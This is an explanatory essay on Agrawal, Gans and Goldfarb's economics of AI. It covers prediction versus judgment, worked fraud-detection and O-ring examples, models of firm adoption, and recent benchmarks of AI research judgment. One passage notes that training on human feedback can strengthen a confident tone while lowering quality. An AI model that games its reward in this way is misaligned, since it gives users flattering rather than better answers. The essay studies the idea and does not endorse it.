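# The Prediction Machines Framework of Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb

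## The authors and the idea of cheap prediction

The prediction machines framework is an account of the economics of artificial intelligence by Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto. Its central claim is that recent AI amounts to a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define as using known information to generate missing information. They use this fall in cost to work out which skills, assets and firms will gain or lose value. They presented the idea to managers in *Prediction Machines* (2018), extended it in *Power and Prediction* (2022), and developed formal versions in academic papers.

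All three hold chairs at the university's Rotman School of Management, Agrawal and Gans in strategy and entrepreneurship and Goldfarb in marketing and AI. Agrawal founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a Toronto program that helps science-based start-ups grow. Gans is its chief economist and Goldfarb its chief data scientist. The three also helped organize the field through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organization. They edited the 2019 volume from its first conference on the economics of AI, held in Toronto in September 2017. Goldfarb now co-leads the NBER's initiative on digital economics and AI, and Agrawal is a co-editor of a second volume, from a conference at Stanford in September 2025. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek explain in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that the contributors had to assume that AI already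 matches or exceeds people in nearly every cognitive domain, and then work out what follows.

In their NBER disclosures, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb report commercial interests in AI. Agrawal and Gans earn book royalties and fees for speaking and consulting. Goldfarb runs an AI strategy consultancy whose clients have included Microsoft and Meta. All three hold stakes in technology companies or start-ups.

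### What counts as prediction

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, describe prediction as using known information to generate new information. This is broader than everyday usage because the new information need not be about the future. Software that estimates the chance that a mass in a patient's liver is benign is making a prediction about the present, and a bank's fraud detector makes one about a past payment. Classification also counts as prediction, because the category is the missing information.

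The definition excludes an older kind of AI. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers mostly asked human experts for rules and wrote programs that followed them. Those programs played good chess and guided factory robots, but they could not cope with more complex, less controlled settings. People recognize faces easily, for example, but struggle to explain how, so they cannot give a programmer the rules. Machine learning avoids this problem by starting from examples. Given many photographs labeled with names, a program can find the patterns in the images that go with each name.

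Agrawal and colleagues argue that recent advances in AI all involve machine learning and that machine learning is prediction. Agrawal put this more bluntly in an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economics of AI* (2024), saying that there is "no ghost in the machine", only computational statistics. They take no position on whether human intelligence is also fundamentally prediction, as Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, believes.

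### What happens when the price falls

The authors start their economic analysis of any technology by asking what it makes cheaper. In McKinsey Quarterly's *The economics of artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the first book, Agrawal uses the example of semiconductors, which made arithmetic cheap. At first people did more of the arithmetic they were already doing, much of it for governments and the military. Then engineers began to turn other problems into arithmetic, including photography, which had relied on chemistry and film. This raised the value of the hardware and software in digital cameras and lowered the value of the parts in film cameras.

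Agrawal expects prediction to follow the same course. Banks already used statistics to catch fraud and retailers already forecast their stock, so both will do more of it. The bigger change comes from problems that nobody used to regard as prediction. Engineers once programmed autonomous vehicles with instructions such as "if a person walks in front, stop". This worked in a warehouse but failed on a city street, where darkness, rain, children and other drivers' indicators create more conditions than anyone can write down. In the newer method, a human drives a car fitted with cameras, radar and laser sensors, and the machine is trained to predict what a good human driver would do. Each wrong prediction leads to a correction in the model, until the predictions are good enough to drive the car.

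Translation also became a prediction problem. Developers train a model on thousands of documents that professionals have translated for the United Nations, multinational companies and others, rather than teaching it rules and then exceptions, as students of Spanish learn them. The model then predicts the Spanish version of a new English sentence.

The rest of the argument concerns complements, which people use with prediction, and substitutes, which they use in place of it. Agrawal's example for the Technology Policy Institute is golf. When golf clubs get cheaper, more people buy them and then want golf balls, so balls, a complement to clubs, become more valuable. If some of the new golfers have given up tennis, demand for rackets, a substitute, falls.

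Human prediction is the main substitute for machine prediction. Agrawal considers it noisy and biased, and expects it to lose value. Data, judgment and action are complements. Developers need data to train models. The authors define judgment as working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. A fraud detector can estimate the odds that a payment is fraudulent, but somebody has to decide how much worse it is to pay a thief than to turn away an honest customer. Action matters because a prediction has to be used. One start-up at the Creative Destruction Lab built an accurate forecast of demand for yogurt, but Agrawal says the forecast is worth nothing unless a grocer uses it to decide how much to buy.

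This is ordinary price theory. It gives the direction of changes but not their size, and it applies only if the price falls. Scott Wallsten, who conducted the 2024 interview, raised a point from the economist Catherine Tucker that most digital goods cost almost nothing to copy, but every answer from a large model costs money to produce. Agrawal agreed that this holds in the short run. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, companies rushed to build large models, and the supply of chips could not keep up. In the longer run, Agrawal expects the cost of a prediction to fall towards the cost of the electricity used to produce it. The thesis is about price adjusted for quality, so it can hold even if a company's total bill for AI rises.

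### Generative AI

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argue in *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine*, a *Harvard Business Review* article, that programs that write essays and draw pictures are also prediction engines, even though writing an essay does not resemble forecasting. Agrawal had described the mechanism to the Technology Policy Institute a few months earlier. A model that has processed the text of the internet assigns a probability to each possible next word. It draws one word according to those probabilities, then draws the next based on the words so far, and repeats this until it has produced an essay.

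The authors' advice to businesses therefore has not changed. The quality of the data limits the accuracy of the output, and people still have to judge how to use it. Agrawal and colleagues again use credit card fraud to illustrate the need for judgment. Goldfarb has likewise told the Rotman School of Management that the technology is at its core a prediction machine, and that its uses have multiplied as its predictions became better and cheaper.

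### How much the label explains

This is a sound account of how a language model produces text. How much follows from it is harder to settle, and critics on both sides have attacked the label.

This definition of prediction may be too broad. Read literally, using "known information to generate new information" describes what a pocket calculator does, yet the authors treat arithmetic as a different input that a different technology made cheap. They must mean inference from data or experience, but even that is broad. The 2019 chapter counts reinforcement learning as a prediction tool, although a program using that method learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, a process that involves choosing at least as much as forecasting.

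The driving example has the same problem. A prediction of what a good driver would do already contains the driver's sense of what matters, such as braking for a child even if it makes the passengers late. Agrawal maintains in the same McKinsey Quarterly commentary that "AI doesn't do judgment". Both statements can be true if the human drivers supplied the judgment during training, but then they supplied it once and the machine reuses it on every trip. If a model can predict what a person of good judgment would decide, some of the work the authors list as a complement to machine prediction becomes a substitute for it, and one can't tell from the word "prediction" when that will happen.

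Other critics accept that AI predicts but think prediction is too small a part of deciding. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, reduce the argument of *Prediction Machines* to a chain that runs from data to information to prediction to decision. They object that the chain starts with data, which records the past. Someone who wants to do something new often needs data that does not exist yet, and has to believe in the project, against the available evidence, for long enough to produce it.

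Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte observed that no bird heavier than fifty pounds can fly and inferred that people never would. In 1903 the *New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and built a wind tunnel to get measurements that nobody had. In a thought experiment, Felin and Holweg argue that a language model trained on everything written up to 1633 would have predicted that Galileo was wrong, because almost all of its texts put the Earth at the center of the universe.

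Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example of flight with hindsight, and most beliefs that defy the evidence are wrong. Much of their paper also attacks the idea that the mind is a computer, which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb never needed. Some of their other arguments fit within the framework. If a prediction machine cannot supply original theories and new experimental data, then these are complements to it, and cheap prediction should make them more valuable. Felin and Holweg come close to saying this when they warn that companies with identical prediction machines will have identical strategies. The two sides do disagree about scope. *Prediction Machines* puts prediction "at the heart of making decisions under uncertainty", while Felin and Holweg would keep it for routine decisions.

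*A Review of "Theory Is All You Need" by Felin and Holwig*, by Rosco Hunter, replied to an early version of their paper in April 2024. Hunter points out that an experiment is a sequence of actions, so a model that learns to predict the next appropriate action, as it now predicts the next word, could run experiments and test its own theories. This seems right, and it removes the barrier that Felin and Holweg saw. It is also awkward for the prediction machines framework, because calling a system a prediction machine no longer tells us what it can't do.

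The argument continued in 2026 in a debate published as *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026). Felipe Csaszar, a strategy professor at the University of Michigan, objected that people also learn only from past experience. He noted that chess and Go programs became superhuman by combining a fairly rough estimate of which positions are good with a search through enormous numbers of them. Felin maintained that AI looks backward, and proposed testing the Galileo example with language models trained only on texts from before a cut-off date. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained such models, some with a cut-off of 1913.

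Evidence on new businesses, where Felin's side ought to be strongest, is mixed. Csaszar cites a 2024 study in which experienced investors rated a language model's business plans above plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a leading start-up accelerator. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* describes another study, co-authored by Csaszar, in which AI began to surpass people at predicting which ventures would succeed. On the other side, *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, by Felin and Sako, cites research on venture capital firms that invest with the help of machine learning. Those firms lean towards start-ups that resemble earlier ones and are less likely to have a major success. The first study is weaker than it sounds because it measured investors' ratings rather than returns, while the venture capital research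 dates from 2023 and concerns an earlier generation of tools.

Felin and Sako also rely on simple puzzles that language models got wrong, such as how many sisters Alice's brother has. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and their failures don't show what current models can do. Felin and Holweg wrote that a language model "does not reason", though they allowed in a footnote that future systems might. That claim is now outdated, and Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek already describe models that engage in sophisticated reasoning.

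None of this refutes the authors' account of how AI works, but it does show that little about AI's future value follows from that account. The three authors had the mechanism right in 2018, yet Agrawal told the Technology Policy Institute that although they had imagined many of the later applications, they "certainly didn't imagine" them arriving so quickly. Even specialists in language processing did not know how much a model would improve when its developers made it much larger. The introduction to the transformative AI volume describes a move from "specialized prediction machines" to potentially general-purpose cognitive systems. That is hard to reconcile with "still just a prediction machine" unless the older phrase refers only to the mechanism. The economics depends on the range of tasks AI can do. A system that forecasts, weighs the options and then acts leaves less complementary work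 for people, whatever statistical methods it uses.

The value of a prediction also depends on the organization buying it. The introductory essay to the journal issue that carried the 2026 debate, also titled *Can AI Do Strategy?*, sets out two separate scales. One ranks strategic tasks by the causal reasoning they require, from extending a trend to inventing a new kind of business. The other tracks how much discretion an organization will give a machine, which depends on whether anyone can measure the machine's performance. A grocer can check a yogurt forecast within days. A plan to enter a new industry may take years to evaluate, so a company might reasonably refuse to delegate it even to a system that reasons very well. Even a forecast that proves accurate can be worth little until the company changes other decisions around it, a situation for which the authors later coined the term "system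 solution".

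## Prediction, human judgment and who decides

A bank deciding whether to approve a card payment has to weigh the chance of fraud against the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose that refusing an honest customer costs $20 in lost business and paying a thief costs $180. The bank should then refuse any payment with more than a 10% chance of fraud, because $20 is a tenth of the two costs combined. If honest customers take offense more easily, and each wrongful refusal costs $60, the cut-off rises to 25%. The cut-off changes because the bank judges the costs differently, even though the fraud detector's predictions are the same.

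Standard decision theory takes these payoffs as known. In their 2019 chapter, Agrawal and colleagues assumed instead that someone has to spend time and effort discovering them, and asked whether better prediction makes that effort more or less valuable.

### The 2019 model

Their model has two possible states of the world and two actions. The safe action always has a payoff of S. The risky action has either a high payoff, R, or a low payoff, r, and S lies between them. The decision maker uses prediction to learn which state they are in, and judgment to learn the risky action's payoff in a given state. For example, a doctor might know which disease a patient has but not whether surgery for it does more good than harm.

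In an example with R = 10, r = 0 and S = 6, each state is equally likely, and in each state the risky action is equally likely to yield 10 or 0. Without prediction or judgment, the risky action is worth 5 on average, so the decision maker chooses the safe action and gets 6. Prediction alone doesn't help, because someone who knows the state but not what the risky action yields in it still values that action at 5 and chooses the safe one.

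Judgment alone helps a little, if it costs nothing. The decision maker now knows what the risky action pays in each state but not which state has occurred. In a quarter of cases, the risky action pays 10 in both states, so the decision maker takes it. In all other cases, the safe action, which pays 6, is better. The average payoff is a quarter of 10 plus three quarters of 6, which is 7. With both prediction and judgment, the decision maker gets 10 half of the time and 6 the other half, for an average of 8. Prediction therefore adds nothing without judgment and adds 1 with it, so the two are complements.

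But judgment normally takes time. In each period of thinking, the decision maker has only some chance, λ, of working out the payoff, and delay makes the result less valuable. Agrawal and colleagues combine these into one measure of the quality of judgment, λ̂ = λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ), where δ is today's value of a dollar received one period later. λ̂ is the share of the payoff's value that remains, on average, after the delay. If the chance of success is 50% in each period and each period of delay reduces the value by 10%, λ̂ is about 0.91. In the example, the value of a perfect prediction changes with λ̂ as follows.

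| Quality of judgment (λ̂) | Best result without prediction | Best result with prediction | Value of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |

At 0.7, thinking is so slow that the decision maker does better to play safe at once, even with a prediction. At 0.8, thinking is worthwhile only with a prediction, because the decision maker can then concentrate on the state that has actually occurred. At 0.9, it is worth thinking about one of the two states even without a prediction. Once judgment is nearly perfect, it is worth thinking about both, whereas a prediction would remove the need to think about the state that hasn't occurred. From about 0.94 upwards, further improvements in judgment therefore help a decision maker without a prediction more than one who has it, and the value of prediction falls from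 its peak of about 1.2 to 1.0. Prediction and very good judgment are substitutes in this sense, although prediction is still worth having.

The credit card example fits this model less well than it seems. The bank already knows that it should approve honest payments and refuse fraudulent ones. It has to compare the costs of its mistakes only because its fraud detector can be wrong, so a perfect detector would make that judgment unnecessary. Better prediction raises the value of judgment most where people don't know what to do even when they know the facts.

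Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also considered a world with many states. When a machine learns to recognize another state, it becomes worth working out the best action for that state, so better prediction creates work for human judgment. But they expected machines to handle the most common situations, because someone already knows the best action and can program it. Machines could also handle the rarest situations, where nobody can improve on a default. People would still decide the cases in between, at least until someone studied how they judged those cases and programmed machines to do the same.

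### Can a machine learn judgment?

Agrawal and colleagues assumed that the judge is human, though this arithmetic doesn't require it. They wrote in 2019 that, beyond some rudimentary experiments in closed environments, an AI had no way to work out what people value, and that judgment was "not a prediction problem".

AI developers now train models to predict human preferences. Gans (2026) describes the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. Reviewers compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices. They then adjust the language model to produce more of the answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. The reward model uses known preferences to estimate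 unknown ones, which fits Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's definition of prediction.

People supply the judgment once and the machine reuses it, as with the drivers who train autonomous cars. In the basic 2019 model, however, the decision maker loses knowledge of a payoff once the decision is made and has to exercise judgment again next time. Agrawal and colleagues say that most of their results hold if people learn from experience. But if a machine can store the judgment of a few thousand reviewers and apply it to millions of decisions, cheaper prediction no longer creates new work for human judges with each decision.

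Gans asks whether developers should build preferences into a model during training or apply them afterwards. Suppose the bank with the 10% cut-off uses a detector trained only for accuracy, which sorts payments into two equal groups with fraud risks of 1% and 15%. The bank approves the low-risk group and refuses the high-risk one. The developers then retrain the detector to penalize missed fraud more heavily. The bank could end up making the same decisions if data and computing power were unlimited, but Gans shows that, with realistic limits, such weighting can weaken the incentive to draw distinctions. The new detector might sort payments into groups with risks of 7% and 9%. Both are under 10%, so the bank approves everything and loses an average of $10 on each payment it would previously have refused. Moving the cut-off can't fix this, because each group now mixes safe and risky payments.

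The proof depends on the weighting having this effect, and Gans warns that some common ways of setting the weights don't guarantee it. A less informative tool with the preferences already built in can also lead to better decisions when people find probabilities hard to use. Gans cites a study in which many radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments, even though they knew the AI's probabilities were reliable.

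Gans finds that training language models on human feedback works well if the goal is stable and the reward model measures it correctly. If users want different things, a model trained towards one balance of helpfulness and caution will serve some of them worse. If reviewers tend to reward a trait that merely accompanies quality, such as a confident tone, heavier training can strengthen that trait while reducing quality. Gans still treats judgment as coming from people, but the line between prediction and judgment, which the 2019 chapter presented as a limit of the technology, is now partly a design choice.

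Human feedback teaches a model which finished answers people like. Deciding what to try next on an unsolved problem looks harder to learn. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI models on part of this skill in *TasteVal*, using eight open-ended problems in AI research, including selecting training data and modeling human preferences. AI models and 24 human experts designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote all the code so that differences in programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on a single advanced chip.

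Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 performed best, using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and told the models how they would score the results, so the test did not measure whether the models could decide which problems matter. When they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by half or more, although four tasks were too few to make the drop statistically significant. They also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component, and the human experts didn't produce one either.

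Models do less well when the only standard is expert opinion. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. There were only 92 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points, and nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. Still, the two tests suggest that the 2019 assumption was too strong. Models can now beat experts at some kinds of judgment when they have a clear score to aim at, though the evidence that they can do so without one is much weaker.

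### "Bicycles for the mind"

The decision maker in the 2019 model chooses from a fixed set of actions, so the model leaves out the skill of deciding what to try next. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) adds this skill, and takes its title from Steve Jobs, who called the computer a bicycle for the mind. In its model, a person improves a piece of work in rounds. Each round begins with a chance of spotting something to improve, called opportunity judgment. The person then puts effort into the improvement, and implementation skill determines how effective that effort is. A successful improvement is valuable only if the person also knows what to do with it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call this payoff judgment and equate it with the judgment in their earlier work. The process ends when the person fails to spot another opportunity.

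A tool such as design software or an AI model makes implementation easier, so people put in less effort and get more benefit from each improvement. It is worth most to people who find many improvements. If γ is the chance of spotting an opportunity in each round, the expected number of improvements is γ/(1 − γ), ignoring discounting, which is one for someone with a γ of 0.5 and four for someone with a γ of 0.8. A tool that adds $100 to the value of each improvement is therefore worth $100 to the first person and $400 to the second. This is why Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that opportunity judgment, the ability to spot opportunities, always complements the tool.

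Payoff judgment complements an AI tool only if the tool still makes success more likely after people reduce their effort in response to it. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 85% of patients correctly alone, but makes less effort when using an AI and gets 80% right. The tool may still be worthwhile because it saves effort. But it is worth less to a doctor who knows how to treat every disease than to one who often has no treatment to offer, because the first doctor loses more from each missed diagnosis.

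The word "always" in the result for opportunity judgment assumes that the tool doesn't spot opportunities itself. The authors acknowledge that generative AI provides aspects of both kinds of judgment, and the experiments by Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that it can be very good at finding the next thing to try. If an AI raised everyone's γ to 0.8, people who were already at 0.8 would lose their advantage.

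In the same model, a tool can narrow or widen inequality, depending on how workers differ. Under the model's specific formulas, an improvement is worth A·s + θ/s to a worker with implementation skill s, where θ is the quality of the tool and A reflects payoff judgment and the size of the improvement. Suppose A is 100. Without a tool, a worker with a skill of 1 gets 100 from each improvement and a worker with a skill of 0.5 gets 50. A tool of quality 20 adds 20 for the more skilled worker and 40 for the less skilled one, so the gap narrows from 50 to 30. If two workers both have a skill of 1 but one finds one improvement and the other finds two, the tool raises their totals from 100 and 200 to 120 and 240, so the gap widens from 100 to 120.

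If workers differ mainly in implementation skill, the first effect dominates while tools are basic, and inequality falls. As tools improve, differences in opportunity judgment matter more and inequality rises again. If everyone has the same implementation skill, inequality rises from the start. These results concern absolute gaps. In the second comparison one worker still earns exactly twice as much as the other, and the authors note that relative inequality can fall while absolute inequality grows. They also derive a late rise for workers who differ only in skill, but it begins only after their formula gives the least skilled worker negative effort, which is impossible, so any late rise has to come from differences in judgment.

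Agrawal and colleagues use this to reconcile two sets of findings: computers widened pay gaps, while most early workplace studies of AI found that less experienced workers gained most. They suggest that AI may still be in its equalizing phase, but they have little direct evidence for this. The most relevant experiment they cite, by Roldán-Monés in 2024, gave an AI tool to randomly chosen university debaters. Agrawal and colleagues interpret weaker debaters' gains in clarity as help with implementation, and attribute stronger debaters' gains in areas such as credibility and refutation to judgment. The experiment did not measure implementation and judgment separately.

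The paper also argues against full automation. The authors assume that an automated system has to fix its judgment in advance and therefore spots fewer opportunities than a person would. Small losses compound because each missed opportunity can end the process. If automation lowers γ from 0.8 to 0.72, the expected number of improvements falls from 4 to about 2.6. Since better tools also make the person using them more productive, the authors conclude that progress in AI could make full automation less attractive. This holds only if the automated system stays the same while the tools improve, and if machines are worse than people at spotting opportunities. Neither is a safe assumption after the results of 2026.

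### Who gets to decide

When tools do more of the implementation, skill at implementation becomes a weaker reason to put someone in charge. In the 2025 model of teams, control tends to move towards people with better judgment, although the cost of passing information between colleagues can reverse this. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022) had made a broader claim about power in a set of slides. A person who both predicts and judges usually makes the decision too. Once a machine supplies the prediction, someone else in a different place can supply the judgment, and they wrote that this "can change who has the power over the decision".

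In the Technology Policy Institute's *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*, an interview from October 2022, Goldfarb illustrated this with news reports that Amazon's software was automatically firing warehouse workers. He considered the reports largely fiction, but argued that even if they were true, no machine would have made the decision. Somebody at headquarters would have chosen how to measure productivity and how low a score would get a worker fired. That would have moved power from warehouse managers to headquarters. Training on human feedback has a similar effect, since the company that instructs the reviewers sets part of the judgment for all of the model's users.

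Goldfarb's real case was Flint, Michigan, where lead had contaminated the drinking water. Two University of Michigan professors built a model to predict which homes had lead pipes. When the city used it, about 80% of the pipes that crews dug up contained lead. Residents whose pipes were still in the ground complained that this was unfair, and politicians ordered crews to go street by street instead. The share with lead fell to about 20%. Residents went to court, a judge ordered the city to follow the predictions, and the share rose to about 70%. The politicians had been able to overrule the model, but because its predictions were separate from their decision, everyone could see how many fewer lead pipes crews found as a result.

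Goldfarb expects the same visibility to help reduce discrimination. Algorithms that discriminate usually do so because they copy people, but an auditor can test an algorithm more easily than a person. The auditor can submit the same job application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the scores. If there is a problem, the company can change the software. The 2022 slides quote the economist Sendhil Mullainathan: "Changing algorithms is easier than changing people." Gans proposes keeping the prediction neutral and applying fairness rules to the decisions that follow, so that people can inspect and revise the rules without retraining the model.

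Wallsten, who also conducted this interview, objected that Flint had an unusually clear outcome. Crews dug up a pipe and saw whether it was lead. In many other decisions the right answer is harder to measure, but somebody still has to choose a threshold. An employer, for example, never finds out how rejected applicants would have performed. A model trained on past promotions may learn whom managers favored rather than who did the best work, and fairness rules added afterwards can't supply the missing information.

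Goldfarb replied that human decisions are poor and that countries that hold back on AI risk falling behind others. Those are reasons to expect organizations to adopt algorithms, but they don't explain how anyone would recognize a biased algorithm without a reliable outcome to check it against. Being able to correct an algorithm also helps only if the people in control want to do so. A head office could use a single change to remove bias from every branch or to introduce it, and Goldfarb's optimism assumed that "well-intentioned humans" would be running the machines.

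## Why they expected AI to spread slowly

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expected most organizations to adopt AI eventually but slowly, mainly because electricity had spread slowly. Thomas Edison received a patent for the light bulb in 1880, and people saw the potential of electric power almost at once. Yet it took until the 1920s for half of factories to have it, as Goldfarb pointed out in 2024 in Rotman Insights Hub's *Artificial intelligence will change how we work. Is your workforce ready?* Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also cite Devine's (1983) history of electrification, which found that steam engines still supplied around 80% of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century. Electricity had overtaken steam by 1920 and supplied about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor.

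Much of the delay came from factory design. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long metal shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines, so every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. The first factories to electrify mostly kept this layout. They saved some energy because they needed fewer shafts and lost less power to friction. The larger gains came when manufacturers gave machines their own motors. They could then arrange the machines to suit the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings.

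Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use this history to classify uses of AI. A point solution improves one existing decision, and a firm can adopt it without changing anything else. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor was a point solution, and so is a more accurate fraud detector for a bank. An application solution makes a new decision possible and also works on its own, like an app that identifies a plant disease for a gardener who would never have called in an expert. A system solution is worthwhile only if the firm also changes other decisions and procedures that depend on it, as manufacturers did when they redesigned their factories. In *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview with Jim Euchner, Agrawal gives Uber as an example of a system solution.

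Goldfarb uses the airport as an example of a system that is ready for redesign. He argues that the best airports are multibillion-dollar structures with great restaurants and designer shops because passengers have to wait. Passengers can't be sure how long the trip to the gate will take, so they leave home early. With better predictions of traffic and queues, they could arrive just before departure. A phone app could offer those predictions as a point solution, but they would be much more useful if airlines and security staff used the same forecast. An airport that earns money from its shops has little reason to help. Even with better predictions, passengers changing planes would still need somewhere to wait.

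### A forecast without a date

When *Power and Prediction* came out in 2022, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's Prediction Machines website described the current period as "the Between Times", after people have seen a technology's power but before its adoption is widespread. They forecast disruption and expected AI to reach different systems very unevenly, but they gave no date and did not define widespread adoption. In slides from the same year, Agrawal and colleagues cited a 2020 report that only 10% of firms had benefited from their spending on AI.

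Goldfarb came closest to giving a timetable in 2024, when he said that "it kind of feels like we are in the 1880s". Taken literally, that would put widespread adoption in the 2060s. Counting instead from 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton's team at the University of Toronto made a breakthrough in image recognition, would put it in the 2050s. But his comparison is too loose to test.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb expected firms to gain little at first from adding AI to what they already do, and to make large gains only after reorganizing. Large gains at firms that had changed nothing else would be evidence against this view. In 2024 Goldfarb thought most companies were still "just doing what they always did", only slightly better, and that AI had so far been an expense. A year later, Agrawal told Euchner that the real barrier was managing change and aligning people's incentives, rather than the technology.

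### Why a better prediction can be worth nothing

*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) turned this argument into a formal model. In its main example, one person at a retailer decides which product to recommend to each customer, and another decides which products to stock. They have the same goal, but the stock manager can't see the recommendations.

Suppose one popular product is the best match for half of a retailer's customers. Without AI, the retailer recommends it to everybody, and the stock manager always has it available. A correct recommendation is worth 3, and having the recommended product in stock is worth 1.

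In a modular firm, the retailer can earn either amount without the other. Agrawal and colleagues give Amazon as an example, following the economist Timothy Bresnahan. An Amazon customer may buy a product that isn't the best match if it is in stock and convenient. In a tightly linked firm, the retailer earns 6 if both decisions are right and nothing otherwise. Stitch Fix, which chooses clothes for its customers and sends them out, is closer to this kind of firm. If a customer returns a garment, it doesn't matter how efficiently the company bought and shipped it.

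| | Modular firm | Tightly linked firm |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2.5 | 3 |
| AI for recommendations only | 3.5 | 3 |
| AI plus communication | 4 | 6 |

Without AI, the modular firm always earns 1 for matching its stock and earns 3 half of the time for a correct recommendation, so it averages 2.5. The tightly linked firm earns 6 half of the time, so it averages 3.

Now suppose an AI always identifies the best product for each customer. Recommendations begin to vary, but the stock manager can't see them and keeps preparing for the popular product. The modular firm now earns 3 every time for its recommendations, while its income from matching stock falls from 1 to 0.5, so it earns 3.5 in total. The tightly linked firm always recommends the right product but has it ready only half of the time, so it still earns 3 and would be worse off if it paid anything for the AI.

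The firm can solve the problem by having somebody tell the stock manager whenever a recommendation differs from the usual one. Both decisions are then right every time. The modular firm earns 4 and the tightly linked firm earns 6, each minus the cost of sending a message for half of the customers.

The retailer therefore does better with tight links if it has no AI, with a modular structure if it has AI but its two managers don't communicate, and with tight links again once they do. Bresnahan had predicted that AI would spread mainly in modular organizations. Agrawal and colleagues agree that this is true if firms don't reorganize, but find that tightly linked firms gain most if they do. The published version, *Artificial intelligence adoption and system‐wide change* (2024), describes the same result in terms of interdependencies rather than modularity.

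A modular firm may also be better off without AI. In the model, a firm without communication follows the AI only if being right about the customer is worth more than keeping the two decisions aligned. If a correct recommendation were worth only 1 and matching stock were worth 3, AI alone would reduce the modular firm's income from 3.5 to 2.5. A firm whose customers nearly all want the same thing also has little use for prediction. The Book of the Month Club, launched in 1926, sent every subscriber the same book and could plan its shipping around it.

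The model explains why a good prediction can leave a firm no better off, but not why adoption should take decades. It doesn't include time, and its only cost of reorganizing is the cost of messages. With the numbers above, a tightly linked firm gains from AI with communication as long as each message costs less than 6. Agrawal and colleagues also point out that a machine's prediction is easier to pass on than a human one. If AI makes coordination cheap, the same model predicts fast adoption. The two managers in the model also share a goal, so neither resists the change or fears losing power over a decision, although Agrawal considers incentives part of the main barrier to adoption.

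History gives better support for long delays. *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies* (Rinehart, 2024) describes the automatic telephone switchboard, invented in the 1880s. AT&T had built much of its business around human operators, whose numbers peaked at about 180,000 in the 1930s. Automation began in earnest only in the 1960s and 1970s, and the last hand-operated board in the United States closed in 1991. The case shows that dependent activities can hold back a technology for a century, though a few examples can't show how common such delays are.

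### Why firms may have to automate several tasks at once

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) identify another obstacle to gradual adoption. The name refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In O-ring production, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the rest. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can do the remaining ones better.

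Suppose making a product takes three tasks, and the product is worth $1,000 if the worker does all of them perfectly. A worker who gives a third of the day to each task does each one at a third of the ideal quality, so the product is worth only $37. A machine can do any one of the tasks at 90% quality and costs $300. If the firm buys one machine, the worker can spend half of the day on each remaining task, and the product is worth $225, which is less than the price of the machine. If it buys two, the worker can spend the whole day on the last task and do it perfectly. The product is then worth $810, which leaves $210 after paying for both machines, so the firm gains from buying two machines but loses from buying only one.

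Machines can improve steadily for years without firms buying them, and then firms may automate several tasks at once. This is consistent with a slow start, but the transition afterwards need not be slow. Electric motors did one kind of work, whereas a general-purpose AI model can improve at many tasks at the same time, so a firm may not have to wait long for the set of tools it needs.

### The case for fast adoption

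Manufacturers often needed a new building to get the full benefit of electricity, whereas a person can use AI by opening a web page. More than a billion people now use AI, only four years after the release of ChatGPT. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI tools by late 2024, a faster rise than that of personal computers or the internet at comparable stages.

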